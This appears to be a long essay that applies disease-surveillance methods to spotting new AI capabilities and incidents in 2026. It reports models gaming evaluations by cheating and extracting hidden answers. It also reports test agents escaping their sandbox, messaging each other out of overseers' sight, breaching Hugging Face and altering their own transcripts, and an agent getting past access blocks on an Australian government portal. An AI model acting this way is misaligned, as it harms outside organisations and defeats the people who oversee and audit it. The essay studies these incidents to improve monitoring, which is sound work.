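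In April 2026, the best of the earlier models was Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which averaged 16 steps and never finished. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps and was the first model to finish, in three of its ten attempts. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May, reports that a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview (a version saved at a different point in its development) finished six times out of ten, while OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished three times.

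By July, four publicly released closed models had finished the range. Kimi K3 also finished it once in tests by UK AISI and CAISI. The Chinese company Moonshot AI planned to release Kimi K3 shortly after the tests as an open-weight model, which anyone can download and modify.

| Model | Reported in 2026 | Average steps (of 32) | Complete attacks | 95% interval for completion rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
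| Claude Opus 4.6 | April | 16 | 0 of 10 | 0–31% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April | 22 | 3 of 10 | 7–65% |
| Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | May | – | 6 of 10 | 26–88% |
| GPT-5.5 | May | – | 3 of 10 | 7–65% |
| Kimi K3 | July | 17 | 1 of 10 | 0–45% |
| Most capable US models | July | 28.5 | 6 and 7 of 10 | 26–88% and 35–93% |

The intervals are wide because ten attempts is a small sample. If the two versions of Mythos Preview had the same true completion rate, chance alone would produce a gap of at least three complete attacks about a quarter of the time. There is other evidence that the newer version was better, though, because it finished a second range, "Cooling Tower", in three of ten attempts, and the earlier version had never finished it. AISI concluded that a notable jump in capability does not always require a new model release, which is a good reason not to schedule tests by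 release dates alone.

Most of Mythos Preview's lead over Opus 4.6 in average steps came from its three complete attacks, which account for 96 of the roughly 220 steps it took in April. Its other seven attempts averaged about 18 steps, not much more than Opus 4.6's average.

Completion rates can also make steady improvement look sudden. If every step were equally hard and independent of the others, a model would need to succeed at 96.3% of steps to finish 30% of its attempts and at 98.4% to finish 60%, so a gain of about two percentage points per step would double the completion rate. Real steps differ in difficulty and models get stuck at particular ones, so the average number of steps completed is a useful second measure.

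Even a single success matters, because an attacker can sometimes try again. With a true completion rate of 10%, ten attempts would give a 65% chance of at least one complete attack. But failed attempts on a real network might alert somebody. The range has no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, and its designers included a path to completing the attack. AISI therefore inferred from the April results that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access to them, but did not infer that it could attack well-defended ones.

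Failures need careful interpretation too, because a failed test can be closer to an inadequate specimen than to a negative result. For example, Cooling Tower simulates an attack on operational technology, the systems that control industrial equipment. The first version of Mythos Preview failed this test, but it got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network, so AISI did not conclude that it was bad at attacking industrial systems.

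### When a test stops being informative

A test can distinguish between models only if some of them fail some of the tasks. UK AISI and CAISI combine results from several cyber tests on a scale where 400 extra points multiply a model's odds of solving a task by ten. Suppose a model solves half of a set of equally hard tasks. A model 400 points better would solve about 91% of them, one 800 points better would solve about 99%, and one 1,200 points better would solve about 99.9%. Each 400-point improvement is equally large on the scale, but the third would raise the test score by less than one percentage point.

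AISI's suite of shorter cyber tasks is close to this limit. The institute uses it to estimate a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model can complete with a given reliability. Task length is measured by how long a human expert needs. At 80% reliability, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of 16 minutes. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the best models' horizon was doubling every eight months, and in February 2026 it revised this to 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends, but AISI could not say precisely by how much, because only six tasks in the suite take experts eight hours or more, and the longest takes 12. Mythos Preview solved all six every time, and GPT-5.5 solved five every time.

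Six tasks are too few to show where a model's ability ends. Even if they were a random sample of long cyber tasks, six successes out of six would be compatible with a true success rate as low as 61%. AISI limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens because, without the limit, models succeed so often that it cannot calculate a horizon. It acknowledges that the limit understates what the models can do. The capped figures are useful for comparing models over time, but estimating what a well-funded attacker could do requires the uncapped results.

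METR, a research nonprofit that estimates time horizons for software tasks, has a similar problem and considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. In September 2026, the research organisation Epoch AI declared the hardest tier of its FrontierMath mathematics test saturated. The technology outlet QbitAI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6%. The best score when the tier launched in July 2025 was about 5%, on an earlier version of the problems.

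A test that no longer separates the best models can still show how far others lag behind. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put two leading open-weight models four to seven months behind the best closed ones, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025. The comparison included the 32-step range, where the open-weight models still had many steps left to complete.

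Testers need harder tasks to measure the best models. AISI plans ranges with active defenders. Irregular, a company that tests AI models' cyber skills, has a suite called FrontierCyber that uses real software and hardware. According to Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, the suite has no planted vulnerabilities or predefined attack path. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra solved 86 of the 226 challenges, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model.

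Replacing a test means that old and new results are no longer directly comparable, as happened in France when the definition of influenza-like illness changed. AISI partly avoids this problem by using a fixed subset of 70 of its 96 shorter tasks for historical comparisons. Testers could also run both the old and new tests on several models before retiring the old one, to learn how their scores correspond.

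### Three readings for GPT-5.6 Sol

In June 2026, METR had trouble measuring GPT-5.6 Sol for a different reason. METR (2026) found that the model cheated more often than any other public model it had evaluated with the same basic agent software. In one case it hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the tests METR would use to score it. In another it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. METR calculated the model's time horizon at 50% reliability in three ways:

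| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5–40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13–11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | – |

The highest figure is about 24 times the lowest, or roughly four and a half doublings. AISI estimates a doubling time of about 4.2 months in METR's data at 80% reliability. At that rate, the choice of scoring rule makes as much difference as a year and a half of progress.

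METR does not regard any of the three as a robust measurement. Counting cheating as failure can underestimate a model that could have solved the task honestly. Counting it as success gives the model credit for finding flaws in the test, which is a different skill from writing the software. Discarding the cheating attempts left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that were most informative.

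METR had set out to measure skill at software tasks, but the anomaly revealed something about how readily the model broke the rules and how able it was to find and exploit weaknesses in its surroundings. Similarly, the Californian influenza specimens of 2009 tested positive for influenza A but matched no known human subtype. METR noticed the anomaly because it checked how the model had reached its answers. It also had access to the model's chain of thought, the text in which a model reasons before it acts. A tester who kept only the final scores might have reported a very large improvement in software engineering.

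METR then looked for other evidence, as investigators do with an odd laboratory result. Other test scores and the long-term trend led it to believe that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of the best existing models. But OpenAI had supplied those scores, and a confidentiality agreement meant METR needed OpenAI's approval to publish its post. METR writes that the review did not change its conclusions, but it warns the public not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

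METR found it somewhat reassuring that the model's cheating was fairly easy to see, because this suggested that OpenAI would also notice more dangerous tendencies. METR would worry more if later models showed far fewer of these problems, since the models might have learned to hide them. Health departments have a similar difficulty when reports of a disease fall, because either the disease or the reporting may have declined.

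Other models besides GPT-5.6 Sol have also cheated. The Decoder reports that AISI found cheating by all five models it examined in cyber tests, from 7.8% of runs for Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4. Testers could therefore treat cheating as a second condition to monitor, with its own case definition and baseline. METR believes the wording of prompts and tasks can affect how often a model cheats, so testers would have to keep the instructions constant.

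### Inferring capability in neighbouring domains

In its comparison of open-weight and closed models, AISI warns readers not to draw inferences about other capabilities from its cyber results. Such inferences would be useful if they were reliable, because no one can test everything.

Model rankings can differ between tests even within cyber. On AISI's shorter tasks, the open-weight model GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. On the 32-step range, it got only as far as Opus 4.5, released almost seven months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro, another open-weight model, matched Opus 4.5 on the shorter tasks but fell behind the weaker Sonnet 4.5 on the range. AISI treats the range comparison as weaker evidence because it has only a few ranges. It also cannot tell whether a model stalls because it lacks cyber skill or cannot sustain a long plan.

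Kimi K3 is a clearer example. It averaged 17 steps on the range, slightly better than Opus 4.6, and finished one attack. UK AISI and CAISI also gave it ExploitBench, a set of 41 tasks in which a model tries to turn known flaws in browser software into working attacks. The most serious outcome is arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any program on the target. The most capable models achieved this on an average of 20 tasks, while Kimi K3 did not achieve it on any. Someone who knew only its range results would probably have overestimated its skill at writing exploits.

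However, AISI's doubling time of 4.7 months for cyber tasks is close to the 4.2 months it calculates for METR's software tasks, so the two skills seem to have improved at similar rates. But cyber attacks involve a lot of programming, so this similarity is weak evidence about progress in biology or persuasion. Two skills can also improve at the same rate while one remains far behind the other.

After a sudden improvement in one domain, it is better to test related domains sooner than planned than to infer their results from that improvement. Testers could decide which to test first based on how closely scores in different domains have moved together in the past, but this works only for domains that already have a test.

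## Nonspecific signals of unanticipated AI capabilities

Fever is useful to epidemiologists because many diseases cause it, including diseases nobody has named, and because nurses already record it. To notice an AI capability that no one has tested, monitors would similarly need a sign that many different new abilities would affect and that somebody already records. AI has no agreed equivalent, but four kinds of data could plausibly serve: changes in what people use a model for, tasks that one model assigns to another, reports from users and testers, and anomalies in security or operations records. The people who collect these data rarely call the work syndromic surveillance, so this is again an argument by analogy.

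Existing lists of AI warning signs tend to be too specific to detect unanticipated capabilities. *Something Mysterious Is Happening* (Tkeshelashvili et al., 2026) names seven kinds of behaviour that could signal progress towards a loss of human control, including deception, self-preservation and unauthorised acquisition of resources. The method, borrowed from intelligence agencies, resembles treating every case of acute flaccid paralysis as possible polio, because the watchers choose each sign with a particular danger in mind. A model that had become very good at working out where a photograph was taken, for example, might show none of the seven.

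The table compares the four kinds of data. The delays are rough judgements.

| Source of signals | Data | Baseline | Likely delay | Main confounder | Confirming test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clustered usage | Groups of similar conversations | Each group's usual share | Days to months after release | New users, products or prices | Same tasks for old and new models |
| Open-ended probing | Tasks one model sets another | The previous model's results | Hours to days, possibly before release | Scoring errors | Tasks whose answers people have checked |
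| User and tester reports | Posts, complaints, test notes | Usual reports per user or tester | Days after release, or earlier for testers | Publicity and selective sharing | Blind test on fresh examples |
| Security and operations records | Alerts, logs, outages | Normal traffic and account activity | Minutes to months | Human attackers, faults, authorised tests | Tracing the actions to a model's run |

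### Changes in what people use a model for

*Clio* (2024) describes a system that Anthropic built to study how people use its Claude models while protecting their privacy. One model extracts features from each conversation, such as the topic and the task requested, leaving out personal details. A second converts these features into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that are similar for texts with similar meanings. The k-means algorithm then groups the conversations into clusters. A third model summarises each cluster, and a fourth checks the summaries for any remaining private information. Analysts can start with a broad category such as writing assistance and work down to a narrow one such as help with a dark comedy.

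Clio doesn't need anyone to choose the categories in advance. It shares this advantage with MUSES, the program that learned new topics from emergency complaints in New York. If a cluster of conversations about a task appears or grows soon after a new model comes out, people may have discovered that the model can now do that task well.

Anthropic's later usage reports contain at least one change of this kind. According to the *Anthropic Economic Index report* of September 2025, requests to create new code rose from 4.1% to 8.6% of Claude conversations in about eight months, while requests for debugging fell from 16.1% to 13.3%. Anthropic suggested that users spent less time fixing code because its models had become more reliable. In January 2026 the company added Claude's own estimates of how complex each task was and whether the model had succeeded. If those estimates are accurate, a rise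 in success would be more direct evidence of capability than a rise in use. But the reports come out months apart, and they sort much of the data by a US government list of occupational tasks. An unfamiliar use is hard to classify with a preset list, as an unfamiliar illness was with New York's preset syndromes.

A topic's share of conversations can also change for reasons unrelated to the model. Suppose 200 of every 1,000 conversations are about homework and 10 are about identifying places in photographs. In the summer, homework falls to 50 conversations and nothing else changes. Photographs now account for 10 of 850 conversations, so their share has risen by 18% even though their number is the same. Counting conversations per active user would avoid this mistake, but a price cut that attracts a different kind of user could still distort the counts. The best test is to write tasks like those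 in the growing cluster and give them to the old and new models. If the old model does equally well, the growth comes from a change in users, not in capability.

Rare uses are harder to detect because Clio leaves out clusters with few conversations or few users. *CLIOPATRA* (2026) gives fewer than 50 conversations as an example of such a cutoff. In a sample of a million conversations, a use would have to account for at least one in 20,000 to appear. A use that began with one conversation in the sample and doubled every week would cross the cutoff in the seventh week. Even before that, k-means would put each unusual conversation into the nearest existing cluster, much as a syndromic system divides victims of one poisoning among several syndromes. Anthropic could lower the cutoff, but small clusters make people easier to identify, and *CLIOPATRA* describes how attackers could extract private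 information from such summaries.

### Probing by another model

Usage data reveal only what people have tried. *Automated Capability Discovery via Foundation Model Self-Exploration* (Lu, Hu and Clune, 2025) instead uses a "scientist" model to propose open-ended tasks and a "subject" model, which can be the same model, to attempt them. The paper reports that this method revealed thousands of capabilities, along with surprising failures, in models from the GPT, Claude and Llama series. Lu, Hu and Clune also surveyed people to check the automatic scoring and found high agreement.

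A count of "thousands" depends on how finely one divides tasks, since writing a sonnet and writing a limerick could count as one capability or two. A monitor would be more interested in how performance has changed, and the natural baseline is the previous model's performance on the same tasks. A large gain in an area nobody had planned to test would be a signal.

The detection formula applies here too. If one proposed task in a thousand falls in an area of unexpected ability, 5,000 tasks have a 99% chance of including at least one such task, and will include about five on average. But if the scorer wrongly passes the subject on 2% of tasks, there will also be about 100 false successes. A person therefore has to check the answers, and for an advanced ability that person may need to be an expert.

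A larger problem is that the scientist model may never propose a task that would reveal an unanticipated capability. If it and the subject model learned from similar text, they may share gaps. A second scientist from another developer would help only if its gaps were different. The scientist also can't reliably score work it is unable to judge. This matters most when the subject is more capable than the scientist, which is likely when testers examine the newest model.

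Anthropic's Petri, released in October 2025, is a related tool for finding troubling behaviour. Researchers write short instructions describing situations to explore, an "auditor" model holds conversations with the model under test, and a "judge" model scores the transcripts. Because people write these instructions, Petri is somewhat less open-ended than the method of Lu and colleagues. An advantage of both over usage data is that a developer can run them before anyone outside the company has the model.

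### Reports from users and testers

Testing before release can't cover everything. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) gives several reasons: a general-purpose model has too many possible uses to assess, some dangers appear only when it interacts with other systems, and some harms take time to develop. People may also find ways to make an existing model more capable, for instance by connecting it to new tools. In the paper's hypothetical case, a developer relaxes a limit on the number of prompts, outside programmers use the change to build much more effective agents (programs in which a model acts by itself), and the developer learns of the resulting misuse from investigative journalists.

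In April 2025, ordinary users discovered that OpenAI's o3 model could often identify where a photograph had been taken, including pictures of restaurants and bars. OpenAI released o3, which could crop, rotate and zoom into pictures as part of its reasoning, on 16 April. The next day, TechCrunch reported in *The latest viral ChatGPT trend is doing 'reverse location search' from photos* that people were giving the model photographs and asking for their locations. The same ability could help a stalker find someone from a picture posted online, and TechCrunch noted that OpenAI's safety report for the model did not address the issue.

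o3's geolocation ability came to light quickly, but it was not unanticipated, since OpenAI had tested an earlier model, GPT-4V, for broad geolocation in 2023. Much of the ability also predated the signal. When TechCrunch compared o3 with the older GPT-4o, GPT-4o usually reached the same correct answer faster, although o3 succeeded on at least one picture where GPT-4o failed. A new feature or a popular post can draw attention to something a model has been able to do for months, so the date of the first report is a poor guide to when the capability emerged.

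Users also share their successes more often than their failures. To confirm such a report, testers would need to use new photographs that are not on the internet, remove the location data from the files, and count every attempt. They should give the same photographs to the previous model.

The second case, later the same month, was about behaviour. OpenAI updated GPT-4o and found that it had become sycophantic, flattering users and endorsing their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. The company completed the release on 25 April and began to withdraw it on 28 April. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that some expert testers had said before the release that the model "felt" slightly off. But the standard evaluations looked good, and users in small trials seemed to like the new version. OpenAI's release process had no specific test for sycophancy. The company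 released the update, and later called this the wrong decision.

The testers' remarks were a nonspecific signal, and the favourable metrics were weak evidence that nothing was wrong. People tend to like flattery, so the results of a trial that measured whether they liked the model could improve because of the fault the testers had partly noticed. OpenAI had also added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which it thought had contributed to the problem.

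Some tester probably dislikes something about every new model, so a vague misgiving isn't by itself a reason to stop a release. Such remarks also look more important in hindsight. Developers could make them easier to judge by collecting them in the same way for each release. If two testers in 20 usually say a model seems odd, and eight say so about a new version, that would be a departure from the baseline even if none of the eight could explain why. The developer could then read the transcripts that bothered those testers and write a specific test.

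During 2025, news stories and lawsuits described people who had become delusional, suicidal or intensely attached to a chatbot after long conversations with it. These accounts could not show how common such problems were. In October, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* defined three categories and estimated that in a given week 0.07% of active users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, 0.15% had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, and 0.15% showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so those percentages come to roughly 560,000, 1.2 million and 1.2 million people.

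The estimates are uncertain. When clinicians judged whether the model's responses were acceptable, they agreed only 71% to 77% of the time. At a prevalence of 0.07%, software that wrongly flagged one user in a thousand would produce more false cases than true ones. OpenAI warned that small differences in measurement could change the figures considerably. The estimates also do not show that ChatGPT caused anyone's illness, because people who are already ill also use it.

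Still, the definitions made repeated measurement possible. OpenAI said it would add emotional reliance and mental-health emergencies other than suicide to its standard tests for future models, alongside its existing tests for self-harm. The signal led to routine testing much as the unexplained lung infection had, except that the first people to report it were describing harm that had already occurred.

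### The Hugging Face intrusion

The most dramatic signals of 2026 came from security records. In July, OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether models can exploit software flaws, on GPT-5.6 Sol and an experimental model it did not intend to release. Agents running these models escaped their isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The timeline below draws mainly on OpenAI's August technical report and Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026).

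| Date in 2026 | Event | Who noticed at the time |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent leaves the first message for others on a shared internal service | Apparently nobody |
| 26 May | Agents use the service to reach the internet | At about this time, an internal OpenAI team sees messages and forbidden internet access |
| 27 June | Agents scan OpenAI's research network | A monitoring tool; on-call staff trace the activity to ExploitGym and let the test continue |
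| 4–5 July | The shared service fails | Responders find that agents have taken control of it, and take it offline |
| 7–8 July | Cyber tests resume; agents reach the internet again | Apparently nobody |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's production systems | Hugging Face detects the intrusion and cuts off access |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack | It knows that AI agents were responsible, but not which model |
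| 19 July | Unusual account activity occurs inside OpenAI | A monitoring tool alerts staff, who see no link to Hugging Face |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files | The two companies compare records and connect the incidents |

On 21 July, OpenAI announced that its models were connected to the attack on Hugging Face. Hugging Face had already reported the attack to law enforcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

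Hugging Face was much quicker than OpenAI. The blogger Dubach, summarising its later timeline, says that the agents entered its production systems on 11 July and lost access on the 13th. Hugging Face used a language model to sort security alerts, and a combination of several alerts revealed the attack. Its staff then used AI to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events in hours rather than the usual days. The commercial models they tried first refused to process the attack data, so they ran an open-weight model on their own computers. They could not tell from the records whose agents these were. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, quotes a finding that the only customer content accessed was five datasets that seemed to concern cyber test problems and their solutions. This was a clue, because an ordinary thief would probably have been less selective.

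OpenAI had earlier signals but did not connect them. The internal team's observation came about 46 days before the break-in at Hugging Face, and the network alert came 14 days before. On 27 June, staff correctly identified the source of the activity and treated it as explained. This mistake is easy to make during a cyber test, where software is supposed to behave like an attacker and alarming events are normal. Activity outside the test's boundaries, whatever its source, would have been a better sign. On 5 and 6 July, the leaders responsible for incident response did not recognize the significance of the messages between agents, although colleagues had seen some in May. *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (Axios, 2026) also describes a training run in which agents increasingly learned to probe their surroundings when their tools failed, and were sometimes rewarded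 for it.

A simple count of unauthorized messages between agents might not have helped. OpenAI went back through one of the training runs behind the experimental model and measured how often agents communicated without permission. The overall rate was roughly constant, but more serious violations, such as passing on data that other agents were not meant to have, rose sharply. A CUSUM on the total would not have raised an alarm. Detecting the rise would have required grading the messages by severity and tracking the serious ones separately, as a hospital might count admissions separately from all visits.

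OpenAI says that its current monitoring, which examines models' written reasoning, would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That is plausible, but OpenAI improved its detection methods after it knew what to look for. New York's health department had the same advantage when it reanalysed the missed school outbreak. No outside group has confirmed OpenAI's claim. At OpenAI's offices, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) studied the agents for *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, but their scope excluded the company's own investigation and its planned remedies.

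The investigators also found that the records were not fully reliable. Agents had researched how to alter the transcripts of their own work, and about 7% of the transcripts examined contained commands that differed from the ones the agents had run. All the falsification the investigators saw was small in scale. They relied heavily on AI to read more than a thousand very long transcripts, and warn that the AI was often unreliable.

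Whether the incident revealed a new capability depends partly on how "capability" is defined. OpenAI already knew that its models were good at cyber attacks, since the test measured that ability. Much of what was new was the agents' behaviour, which went far outside their assignment. OpenAI reports that, in preliminary experiments, the instructions and software it uses in its products can cut the tendency to compromise outside systems more than a hundredfold. The models would do such things less often but would still be able to do them.

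But the investigation did show that the agents could work together, an ability that a test of single agents would miss. Wijk and colleagues counted about 1,200 agents that exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another. About 700 joined the attack. The agents divided up the work and reached some milestones that none could have reached alone. ExploitGym gives each agent its own task and score, so the most informative result was in the messages and files they exchanged. A developer could now build a sentinel test for this ability, with a fixed number of agents, a shared channel and a task too large for any one of them.

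### The Medicare statistics portal

The Australian case happened before the Hugging Face intrusion but came to light after it. On 18 June (19 June in Australia), another internal OpenAI model was working on a question about government spending per person on medicines for skin conditions in Victoria. Its agent got past blocks on the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a public website run by the agency Services Australia, and retrieved both public and non-public files.

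Nobody appears to have noticed the Medicare access for almost two months. After the Hugging Face intrusion in July, OpenAI reviewed billions of old training and evaluation runs to see whether agents had affected anyone else. The intrusion had, in effect, supplied a case definition, which OpenAI used to search its stored records for earlier cases, as epidemiologists do with frozen specimens. OpenAI's security team had documented the Medicare access by 12 August, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, which draws on emails and text messages tabled in the Australian parliament. Axios reports that in the weeks after the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic and Meta also disclosed that their models had hacked real systems during testing.

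The news then travelled slowly. OpenAI emailed Services Australia's address for public tip-offs on 10 September. Staff checked that inbox once a day and found the message on the afternoon of 11 September. They confirmed the vulnerability on the 15th, marked the incident as low impact, told the Australian Signals Directorate (the country's cyber intelligence agency) and took the portal offline. The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute heard on the 19th, nine days after the email.

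Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* reports an 84-day gap between the access to the Medicare portal and OpenAI's email. OpenAI took up to 55 days to learn of the access and another 29 to tell the agency. Both delays are far longer than the 7-1-7 target allows for disease outbreaks. On 16 September, OpenAI published a framework for reporting misbehaviour by its models, along with six reports, none of which appeared to concern the Medicare portal. The framework puts cases that affect another organisation on a slower track for security reasons. It is reasonable not to publicise a flaw before its owner can fix it, but that doesn't explain the 29-day delay in telling the owner.

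The first account was also incomplete. OpenAI's email said its review had found no evidence that the model had accessed credentials, and officials repeated this to their minister on 18 September. On 28 September, OpenAI apologised and set out its findings again in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026). IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026) reports that the files the model retrieved from Services Australia did include credentials, although OpenAI still had no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records. OpenAI's statement also covered activity at three other public bodies, including Victoria's health department, where an exposed access key was used, and the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, where attempts to bypass controls failed and the downloaded material seems to have been public.

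In principle, Services Australia could have detected the access on its own from its logs, which its staff reviewed in September to check OpenAI's account. But one agent requesting statistics from a public website looks much like any other visitor, and unlike the agents at OpenAI in July, this one caused no outage. The model's task had nothing to do with hacking, so OpenAI had little reason to look for an intrusion in that run, and monitoring limited to cyber tests would have missed the access.

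### Signals that can precede harm

The main models in these two cases were internal ones that OpenAI never planned to release, so the distinction between monitoring before and after release does not fit them. The public could not have reported anything odd about these models, and a system that clusters customers' conversations would have had no data on them. To get warning about such models, a developer has to probe them during training and monitor its own operations records.

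Of the four sources, only open-ended probing can reveal an ability without waiting for someone to use it. It is also the least proven. Lu and colleagues showed that it produces many findings, but there is no public evaluation of it comparable to New York's evaluation of its syndromic system. Testers' reports can come as early as probing results, as they did in the sycophancy case, but OpenAI lacked a way to confirm them.

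Clustered usage and users' reports can still come before harm if harmless uses spread first. People who posted about trying o3 on their holiday pictures gave OpenAI a chance to consider the risk of stalking before anyone had documented a case, though a stalker could have read the same posts. There may be no such warning for abilities with few innocent uses, such as making a weapon. The few people interested would have strong reasons to keep quiet, and their conversations would be too few for Clio to show a cluster. In the mental-health cases, users could report the problem only after they or their relatives had suffered from it.

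Security records usually show that something has already gone wrong, but the problem may affect the developer before anyone else. The alert of 27 June would have been an early warning for Hugging Face if OpenAI had stopped the test. For Services Australia, any record could at best help limit the damage.

Access to these data is uneven. Developers hold the conversations, the testers' notes and the operations records. A government can read public reports, inspect its own agencies' logs and probe any model it can access. With open-weight models, even the developer can't see most use, and O'Brien and colleagues exclude such models from their proposals because the developer can't enforce restrictions on them. But anyone with enough computing power can probe an open-weight model for as long as they like, and can test the same model again when a new tool or technique appears.

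## What epidemiological methods have shown when applied to AI incidents

Outside researchers using epidemiological methods have lacked access to developers' records, so they have worked mainly with public reports of harm. Their results show how much anyone can learn from these reports.

Most of the reports come from two databases. Volunteers send news articles, legal filings and other documents to the AI Incident Database (AIID), where editors group them into incidents. The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor uses language models to classify clusters of articles from a news platform as incidents, hazards (events that could plausibly lead to harm) or neither. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) counts 1,460 incidents in the AIID, and 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards in the OECD monitor.

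The OECD monitor's larger count does not necessarily mean it covers more harm. It groups articles within a rolling four-day window, so it may record two incidents if one newspaper covers a death in March and another covers the resulting lawsuit in June. It also picks up articles about general trends. The AIID has fewer duplicates but depends on its contributors, much as France's influenza network depends on volunteer doctors. About 84% of its submissions came from 123 named people, most of whom send in articles they happen to read. Both databases are more likely to include sudden, dramatic harms reported in English than slow or private ones.

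Better coverage alone would not show whether AI was becoming more dangerous, because a count combines three quantities:

Reported incidents = exposure × harm per unit of exposure × share of harms reported

If use of a system doubles, its harm per use halves, and the share of harms that journalists report doubles, then the count of reported harms doubles even though each use is half as risky.

### Correcting the counts

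Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, try to separate these quantities statistically. (Three of the paper's authors also worked on the framework of Mengesha and colleagues, so the two projects are not independent.)

Researchers have made up to three corrections to the monthly counts in the AI Incident Database (AIID). To correct for delay, they estimate how long reports usually take to arrive and scale up the counts for the most recent months. If the database normally holds half of a month's incidents by the time of the analysis, they double that month's count. To correct for exposure, they divide by a measure of use, such as miles driven. To correct for media attention, they estimate how incident counts vary with Google searches on the topic and remove that effect.

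They then look for changes in the corrected series. One tool, an algorithm called PELT, divides a series into stretches with different averages and penalizes each extra division, so that it does not treat every fluctuation as a change. Finally, a set of rules assigns a phase based on how far the risk is from its long-run average and whether it has been rising over the past three months.

| Phase | Meaning |
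|---|---|
| No evidenced occurrence | No incidents on record, which may only mean that nobody has reported any |
| Rare occurrence | Occasional incidents at a very low rate |
| Rapid expansion, unmitigated | Incidents growing faster than use |
| Endemic, unmitigated | A persistently high rate |
| Endemic, mitigated | Continuing incidents, but at a lower rate and with less severe harm |
| Rare, mitigated | Infrequent, mild incidents under effective controls |

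A regulator could respond differently to each phase. Abraham and colleagues suggest that the first two may need only general watchfulness, while rapid expansion or an unmitigated endemic phase calls for immediate investigation.

### The test against California's collision reports

Self-driving cars are one of the few cases in which such a method can be checked. California requires companies that test them on public roads to report every collision within ten days and their total mileage every year, and penalizes companies that don't. Abraham and colleagues compared the AIID's incidents with these reports. They give the study period as 85 months, but their stated dates, January 2019 to February 2025, span only 74.

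| Comparison of the AIID with the mandatory reports | Result |
|---|---|
| Correlation of monthly counts (1 would be perfect) | 0.123 |
| Best correlation after allowing for a delay | 0.199, at two months |
| Months in which both series gave the same phase | 15.3% |
| Agreement expected by chance | 9.7% |
| Changes in level that PELT found in both series | 2 of the 5 in the mandatory reports |

Cohen's kappa is the improvement on chance agreement divided by the largest possible improvement, so 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. With 15.3% agreement observed and 9.7% expected by chance, kappa is (15.3 − 9.7) / (100 − 9.7), or 0.062. The correlation was not statistically significant at any delay of up to six months, so slow reporting does not explain the mismatch.

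Some of the disagreement was unavoidable, however. The AIID had no incidents in 46 of the 85 months, and the rules put such months in the "no evidenced occurrence" phase. California had at least one collision every month, so the two series could not match in those 46 months, which account for most of the 72 mismatches. The series agreed in 13 of the other 39 months, or a third of them.

The series also measured different things. The AIID's 75 vehicle incidents include some outside California and some involving Tesla's driver-assistance software. One is about the navigation app Waze during a wildfire, and another is about allegations that Tesla had misrepresented its technology. A stricter case definition would have excluded these. The test therefore shows that these news-based incidents were a poor guide to collisions in California, but it does not show how much of the mismatch came from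 news coverage and how much from the case definition.

News coverage can make risk appear to rise even as collisions fall. In October 2023, a robotaxi operated by Cruise dragged a pedestrian, and Cruise suspended operations. Its reported collisions fell from between six and eight a month to almost none. But the suspension attracted a lot of coverage, and the average risk measured using the AI Incident Database (AIID) was higher over the following six months than before.

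Adjusting for exposure also affects how incident counts are interpreted. California's published mileage covers December 2020 to November 2024, when companies drove 23.4 million miles and the AIID recorded 39 incidents, or 1.67 per million miles. The monthly count was flat while the rate per mile trended downward. Abraham and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the incidents were due to more driving rather than more dangerous driving, but their test (*p* = 0.274) does not rule out an unchanged rate.

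Mengesha and colleagues have stronger evidence, because they used mandatory federal crash reports. Reported crashes nearly doubled, from 537 in 2024 to 1,021 in 2025, but estimated mileage more than tripled, from 57 million to 187 million, so crashes per million miles fell from about 9.4 to 5.4. The 2025 mileage is an extrapolation, partly from milestones that the robotaxi company Waymo announced, but the crash rate still fell unless that estimate is more than 70% too high.

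### Whether experts read the reports better

Abraham and colleagues conclude that statistics alone are inadequate and that people who know the technology should interpret them. They go further in their abstract, saying the case study shows that an informed panel of experts can determine phases.

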